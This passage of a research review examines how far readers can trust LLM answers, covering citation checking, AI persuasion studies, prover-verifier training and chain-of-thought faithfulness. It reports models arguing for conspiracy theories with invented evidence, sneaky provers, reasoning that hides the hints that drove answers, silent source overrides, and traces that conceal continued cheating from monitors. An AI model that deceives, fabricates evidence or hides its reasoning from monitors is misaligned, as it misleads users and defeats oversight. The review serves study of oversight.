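A citation could make up for a reader's limited ability to judge an explanation, if the reader opens it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT questions of their own choosing and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw answers without citations, and others saw answers with one or five. The citations were either top search results for the answer or random links taken from other people's questions.

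Citations increased trust, and five increased it no more than one. People trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant links, but more than answers with no links. This is less surprising given how rarely participants checked the links. Ding and colleagues counted moving the mouse over a link, which displayed its address, as a check. Even by this generous standard, participants checked only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or about 10%. When they checked random links, their average trust was 7.55, no higher than the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Participants gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, but people who already doubt an answer may be more likely to check it.

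People describe themselves as more careful than this. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, and 13% said they always did. These answers are compatible with the low rate of checking in the experiment, where 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one, but most of them left most answers unchecked.

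About 11% of the survey's respondents said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues warn that checking only then will miss errors that are hard to spot, which may be the kind that more accurate models make. One respondent said they didn't check because "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step". Others trusted the answers because they believed the model draws on the whole internet. That belief about its training history is not a very good reason for trust, since the internet also contains unreliable material such as the advertisement for the stroke drug.

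### What changes people's minds

Experiments on conspiracy theories give more encouraging evidence of how people respond to arguments. Participants describe a conspiracy theory they believe and why they believe it. They rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a language model that argues against it. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2024, these conversations substantially reduced belief, and the effect was still there two months later.

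Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tried to find out why, by changing one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Change to the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9 |
| Model informs instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| Model keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants know the model will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Researchers present the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
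| Model uses no evidence or reasoned counterarguments | 3.8 |

Only the last change, removing the evidence, made a clear difference. It also removed the reasoning and the sources, and the results don't show which of these mattered most. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, so some of the other features may matter a little. In a second experiment, a single message tailored to the participant's belief reduced that belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about something else.

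This supports the first position, which would fail if people responded only to charm. The model did badly when it resorted to stories and emotional appeals, even with people who started about 80% sure of the theory.

It is less clear whether it matters who people think is making the argument. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. The conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs equally well in both groups.

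Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, got a different result with conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Belief fell by about 7 points when participants thought they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a human, though the same model followed the same instructions. The supposed human was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. None of these is an obvious authority on viruses, but participants did see the "human" as more neutral.

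Part of the gap may exist because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, and such people may also be harder to persuade. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* also reports that a model's reputation affects how well it persuades.

Participants in the study by Ballot and colleagues took most of the model's facts on trust during a short conversation. Someone in that position has reason to consider the source, as Loi argues, although here it led people to put more faith in a fictitious student. If they had been able to check everything the model told them, the difference the study found would have been a plain mistake, since the arguments were equally good whoever made them.

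### Arguing for falsehoods

People who respond to facts may respond just as readily to invented ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A language model then argued for or against it. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories false.

With a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had nearly the same effects. In a later experiment with newer models, the researchers gave explicit permission to invent evidence:

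| Model | Change in belief when arguing for | Change in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Nearly nine in ten of Gemini's claims were false, but people still believed the theory more afterwards. A fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points even when the model was instructed to increase it.

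Participants' opinions of the arguments weren't a reliable guide either. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories stronger than the arguments against them, by 4.11 to 3.84 on a five-point scale. Across all four experiments, though, their overall ratings of the model were slightly higher when it argued against the theories.

If a model can argue about as well for a false claim as against it, a convincing argument from it is very weak evidence that its conclusion is true. A convincing answer is usually better evidence than this, because most models are not instructed to mislead. But that depends on how the developer trained the model and what the user asked for, and the reader can't see either in the argument.

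A defender of the first position could say that these participants didn't follow its advice, because they accepted premises they hadn't checked, and a good argument from unchecked premises is still testimony. This reply is fair, and some results support it. When a second conversation corrected the false claims in the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. Large changes of mind were also more common toward the truth, with 16% of people moving by at least 40 points after the model's arguments against the theory, compared with 7% after its arguments for it. But the reply depends on readers checking premises, and people in the study by Ding and colleagues looked at about one in ten of the links they were given.

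Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made a large difference. It raised belief by 4.6 points when promoting a theory and lowered it by 11.0 when arguing against one. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and it often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. In the other conversations, it could still make a false theory more believable by choosing which true facts to mention.

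### More facts, less accuracy

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary political disagreements, where often neither side is simply false. They had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 issues, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

Models were most persuasive when told to provide a lot of facts and evidence. This instruction moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values were less persuasive. But the instruction to provide facts also made the models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% with others.

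People seem to have been persuaded by the amount of information, whether or not it was true. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. They also found no sign that false claims persuaded better than true ones after allowing for the total number of claims. A reader who takes a long list of specific facts as a sign that an answer is well supported is relying on something any model can produce on request.

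Newer models may be able to persuade without sacrificing accuracy. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a chatbot that made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, and 95.7% of those claims passed the accuracy threshold. This is only one model, but it shows that a persuasive answer full of factual claims can also be accurate. Readers still need a way to tell such an answer from one that makes just as many claims but is wrong.

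### Training models to be easier to check

If readers struggle to check a model's reasoning, developers could train the model to write reasoning that is easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with three kinds of model. A small *verifier* learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" *prover* learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" prover learned to write incorrect solutions that the verifier would accept. Training ran in rounds, so the verifier had to learn to reject the sneaky prover's latest solutions.

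The idea is that reasoning a weak program can follow should also be easier for a person to follow. As training went on, people checking solutions under time pressure became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The method therefore helps readers only if the developer gives them the helpful prover. Readers can't tell from a solution which prover wrote it, so they would need to know something about how the model was trained.

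A model trained to write easily checked solutions tends to solve fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Kim and Lee try to reduce this "legibility tax".

### Other models as checkers

Readers could also ask a second model to check the first one's work, since a model doesn't get tired or skip checks to save time. But when Park and colleagues gave their edited explanations to six models, the models showed much the same weakness as people. They caught 70% to 94% of the contradictions and 50% to 88% of the inventions, but only 30% to 68% of the omissions.

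Repeating the check didn't solve the problem. In a smaller test with five checks of each explanation, 58% of the omissions went unnoticed every time. The wording of the request mattered more. Checks caught 31% of omissions when the request was to look for errors in general and 79% when it listed the possible kinds of error, with false alarms on 20% of sound explanations in each case. When the request asked about omissions specifically, checks caught 90% but raised false alarms on half of the sound explanations.

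Suppose one explanation in ten has an omission. With the request that caught 79%, only about 30% of the checker's warnings would be justified, so a reader who investigated them all would waste a lot of time. But only about 3% of the explanations that passed would have an omission, compared with 10% of all explanations. This reduction would be useful if the checker did as well on medical answers as on moral ones.

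The reader now has to trust the checker, which is a language model with its own training history. If it learned from the same text as the first model, it may accept the same false claim about the stroke drug. Lean's kernel doesn't have this problem, because it applies fixed rules that people can inspect.

A checking model is at least easier to test than a model that answers questions. Testers need to know the right answers to measure how often an answering model is right about stroke drugs, but they can test a checker by putting errors into sound explanations and counting how many it finds, as Park and colleagues did. A reader who relies on a checker tested this way is relying on its track record, which covers only the kinds of error the testers thought to plant.

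## Do unstated reasons and omitted evidence matter?

People and programs can only check what an answer contains. But the model may have reached its answer for a reason missing from its explanation, and it may have left out evidence against that answer.

An explanation is *faithful* if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the answer. A faithful explanation can still be bad, as when a model misremembers a formula and openly uses it. If a model copies an answer and then writes a correct proof of it, the proof is a good explanation but not a faithful one.

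### Planting a reason

Researchers usually can't tell why a model gave an answer, so they plant a reason and see whether the model mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer. Then they ask again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the answer switches to C, the hint probably caused it, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the professor.

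Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023. Their hints included suggested answers from a supposed expert and worked examples whose correct answers followed a pattern. The hints changed models' answers, but the explanations didn't mention them. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a blog post, explains that the hints must have affected the answers in some way other than through the written reasoning trace (also called the chain of thought, or CoT). If the question affected the answer only through that reasoning, cases with much the same reasoning should have had the same answer, and they didn't.

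Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues changed or removed a model's reasoning to see whether its answer changed. Mehta's *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists their four tests: asking for the answer without the reasoning, inserting a mistake into the reasoning, rewording it, and replacing it with meaningless filler. If a model gives the same answer when a row of dots replaces its reasoning, the reasoning probably had little effect. In the Claude models they tested, the effect of the reasoning on the answer varied a lot between tasks.

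In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave six kinds of hints to two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models that anyone can download. It used 498 questions, and every hint pointed to a wrong option. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. The table shows how often their reasoning then acknowledged the five hints that Young added as text.

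| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The average was 69.7%, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models were not clearly more faithful than smaller ones.

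These rates depend heavily on the judge. Young's main judge, a language model, judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. His second method counted any telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models. This raised the figure for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. So the models nearly always mentioned the professor, but the two methods disagreed about whether they had admitted relying on the professor's opinion. Young's main judge also scored DeepSeek-R1 at 74.8%, far above the earlier 39%, perhaps partly because his hints were more explicit.

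Anthropic has said that its newer models use such hints too rarely for the test to be informative. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work on...*, a post on work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes this. It reports that all 30 models tested, most of them recent, sometimes followed wrong hints. The models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, by a median of 34 percentage points.

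Part of that gap was luck, because the researchers gave correct hints only on questions that a model had previously got wrong, and models sometimes get such questions right on a second try without help. When the researchers excluded questions that a model ever got right unaided, the gap fell to 19 points. The rest may arise because a model can often build a good argument for a correct answer without mentioning the hint. The newest GPT-5.6 models were more worrying, since they often followed wrong hints and rarely acknowledged them. But their developer releases only summaries of their reasoning, so the hints may have appeared in the full reasoning.

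### What reaches the reader

Readers often see only the final answer, which can omit even more. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint and searched the traces and final answers separately for words connected with it.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and final answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
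| Neither | 11.8% |

A word search is crude, and many of the final answers were a single letter. An answer consisting only of "C" leaves out the hint along with everything else, so nobody would mistake it for an honest account of the reasoning.

A rarer kind of omission is more misleading. In one question about diabetes and urinary catheters, the hint pointed to the wrong option, that diabetic patients are less likely to have mineral deposits on their catheters. DeepSeek-R1's trace included the fact that high blood sugar helps bacteria grow, which supported a different option. But the explanation in its final answer, that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine with fewer minerals to form deposits, appeared nowhere in the trace. A reader would have seen a plausible physiological explanation instead of the reason the model chose the option.

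Some omissions are less serious. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a short explanation can't include everything that influenced an answer, so a missing hint may only show that the explanation is incomplete. They sampled many traces from three small models. With 16 attempts, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, though the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was in attached data or marked with black squares. This suggests that some omissions are due to chance and others are systematic. Even when an omission is due to chance, a reader who sees only one trace can miss a hint that would appear in others.

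Models can also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" The models sometimes argued coherently for "yes" both times, and each argument might look fine by itself. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how hidden information can influence a model's choices as it reasons, while the reasoning stays plausible enough that a search for logical holes finds little.

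### Learning from an incomplete trace

A model's reasoning trace can reveal what the model is doing even if it is not a faithful account. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, treats the trace as a scratchpad in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR reasoned that a model has to write down any working that is too hard for it to do otherwise.

To test this, the researchers gave three models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some of the clues had to be worked out. For example, one was an email that said to add 4 to the solution of a puzzle about a donkey eating pasta. The researchers examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written working, and found only three in which the trace plausibly neither showed the working nor mentioned the clue.

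Another model then judged from the traces, without seeing the clue, whether each solver had used it. It caught 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that hadn't. It did about as well on simple clues, which the solvers often didn't mention. If only one run in 100 used a clue, about four in five of its flags would be wrong.

METR had instructed the models to use the clues, which may have made that use easier to detect. It also expects traces to reveal much less about simple influences, such as a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a similar finding, that traces reveal less when a cue mainly affects the final answer than when it shapes the steps before it. A tendency to leave an unfavourable trial out of the stroke answer is probably a simple influence, because leaving it out takes no calculation.

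*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a related omission, in which models override a source they are supposed to represent faithfully. When GPT-4o did this, it usually discussed the document's organisation in its trace and never mentioned the override. Claude tended to discuss safety in its trace, which would look responsible to anyone who hadn't seen the original instructions.

A trace can also help a monitor even if researchers can't identify what caused the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models hints from an authority. A monitor could tell which answers had changed, but seven analyses of the models' internal workings failed to isolate a compact cause. In a separate study of security flaws, they found evidence of the relevant information inside the models, but the monitor did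 no better than always guessing the most common outcome.

### Why newer traces may reveal less

METR's main result depends on models needing to write down their working, and they now need to do so less. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best earlier models in the test could solve only problems that would take about six minutes. A model like GPT-6 Astra might be able to use many of METR's harder clues without writing anything about them.

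The figure comes from a study by the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that models that predict text better can reason better without a trace. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by models can both increase a model's control over what its trace contains. The researchers call these abilities imperfect measures of how revealing a trace is, but they expect traces to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

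Developers can also train models to write more informative traces. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards traces for being informative about the model's output. The method made traces more revealing in three models whose earlier training had made their traces less revealing. But *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites research in which penalising bad reasoning in the trace led models to keep cheating while their traces showed no sign of it. Someone who judges an answer by its trace therefore has reason to ask how the developer trained the model to write traces.

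### Proofs don't need faithful explanations

None of this matters for a complete proof, such as the one that 131 is prime, because its steps establish the conclusion regardless of why the model wrote them.

The reader has to check those steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* reports that even in school mathematics, correct answers often come with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems. This may not matter to a student who only wants the answer, but a student who copies the method may get the next problem wrong.

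### Three favourable studies out of ten

Unstated reasons do matter when an argument rests on selected evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and there are ten studies of it. Each study has a 70% chance of being favourable if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false, independently of the others. The model cites three of them, all favourable. The reader looks them up and finds that they are real and accurately described.

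If the model picked the three at random, the result is much more likely if the claim is true:

(0.7 / 0.3)³ ≈ 12.7

The reader started with even odds, so the odds are now 12.7 to 1 and the claim is 93% likely to be true.

Now suppose the model would cite three favourable studies whenever it could find them. The reader has learned only that at least three of the ten are favourable. The chance of that is 99.8% if the claim is true, but it is still 61.7% if the claim is false:

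0.998 / 0.617 ≈ 1.62

The claim is now 62% likely to be true. The same three citations support different conclusions depending on a fact about the model, as the single favourable trial did in the comparison with the Monty Hall problem. If the other seven studies were all unfavourable, a reader who knew this would think the claim had about a 3% chance of being true.

Readers usually don't know how a model picks its studies, but even a little suspicion should make a large difference.

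| Chance that the model selects favourable studies | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0% | 93% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 50% | 68% |
| 100% | 62% |

A 10% suspicion has such a large effect because, if the claim is false, a selective model will cite three favourable studies 61.7% of the time, compared with only 2.7% for a model that picks at random.

If a faithful trace showed that the model had looked for favourable studies, the reader would know to use the 62%. A trace that doesn't show this is weaker evidence that the model wasn't selective. Suppose the reader is 50% sure that the model is selective, and the traces of selective models reveal this 70% of the time, about the average rate at which the models in Young's study acknowledged hints. If the trace doesn't mention any selection, the probability of the claim rises only from 68% to 75%.

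The selection may come from the reader's question or a search engine rather than the model's training. A reader who asks "What is the evidence that this drug prevents strokes?" has asked for favourable studies, and a search engine may rank them first. The arithmetic is the same whatever the source of the selection, but the reader can fix a one-sided question by asking a more neutral one.

### Trust in the next answer

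Unstated reasons matter most to someone deciding whether to rely on the model again. Suppose a medical model agrees with any diagnosis the user suggests. Doctors suggest the right one 90% of the time and patients 40% of the time. If only doctors test the model, it will appear 90% accurate. Checking its correct answers one at a time won't expose the problem, because each is correct and the model may have written a good argument for it. A patient who relied on the doctors' results would be misled, since the model is right only 40% of the time for patients.

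A single faithful explanation could show a reader that a model defers to suggested answers. DeepSeek-R1 switched to the professor's wrong answer on 328 of Young's 498 questions, but it often wrote that it was deferring to the professor. These statements didn't make the answers any better, but a reader who saw them would know not to suggest an answer when asking the next question.

Testers could also find the habit without any explanation, by suggesting wrong diagnoses and counting how often the model agreed. The hint experiments measure influence this way, by comparing answers with and without the hint. So a track record from well-designed tests can replace a faithful explanation if the testers know what to vary. They are less likely to think to test for a trait the model picked up unexpectedly in training.

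### Finding the evidence that was left out

One remedy is to ask the model for the strongest evidence against its answer. In the example, the reader might ask for up to three unfavourable studies as well as three favourable ones. If the model finds three of each, the probability returns to 50%, because that outcome is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. If a thorough search finds only two unfavourable studies, the other eight must be favourable, and the probability rises to 99%.

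But if the model would have stopped at two no matter how many there were, the probability should be only 58%. The reader can check that an unfavourable study exists more easily than they can check that the model looked hard for others. Asking for contrary evidence therefore helps most when the model finds some, because when it finds little, the reader still needs to know how thoroughly it searches. A specific request is at least better than a general one, since the models that Park and colleagues tested as checkers caught many more omissions when told to look for them.

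Another remedy is to have a second model argue the other side. Because the reader assigns the sides, they know which way each model is biased. In the example, two models that looked equally hard for evidence on their own sides would give the reader the same information as one model that searched thoroughly in both directions. Neither model needs to be fair, but both need to search thoroughly and have access to the same studies. The reader should compare the studies the models find, because the better debater may be on the wrong side.

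METR points out that two copies of a model would have to coordinate on the same lie to deceive someone who questions them separately. Separate questioning is a good safeguard against invented claims, but it works less well for omissions, because two copies can miss the same trial without coordinating. So can models from different developers, since their training text overlaps. A simpler check is to ask one model a question and then ask the opposite question in a new conversation, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. If the model argues for "yes" both times, at least one of its arguments is wrong. Consistent answers are less informative, because the model may have the same bias in both conversations.

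The third remedy is to choose the search method in advance, as medical researchers do in a *systematic review*. They decide which databases to search, what terms to use and which studies will count, then include every study that qualifies. In the example, the reader could ask for the three largest studies. If all three are favourable, and a study's size is unrelated to its result, the probability is 93% even if the model tends to select favourable studies, because the rule determines which studies it must report. Asking for all ten studies would be even better.

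Having the model follow a stated search rule comes closest to removing the need to know about the model, because anyone can repeat the search and check whether it did. This works less well if the model writes the rule. It may have learned the studies' results in training, so it could propose a date range or minimum study size that happens to exclude the unfavourable ones. The reader can avoid this by using the search method from a published review. Deciding which studies qualify may still take judgement, and a reader who leaves that to the model must either trust it again or check a sample of the studies it rejected.

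A fixed search also can't find studies that nobody published. If investigators tend not to publish disappointing results, the published studies are a biased sample, and even an impartial model would repeat that bias. For drug trials, the reader can search a trial register for studies that finished long ago but have no reported results.
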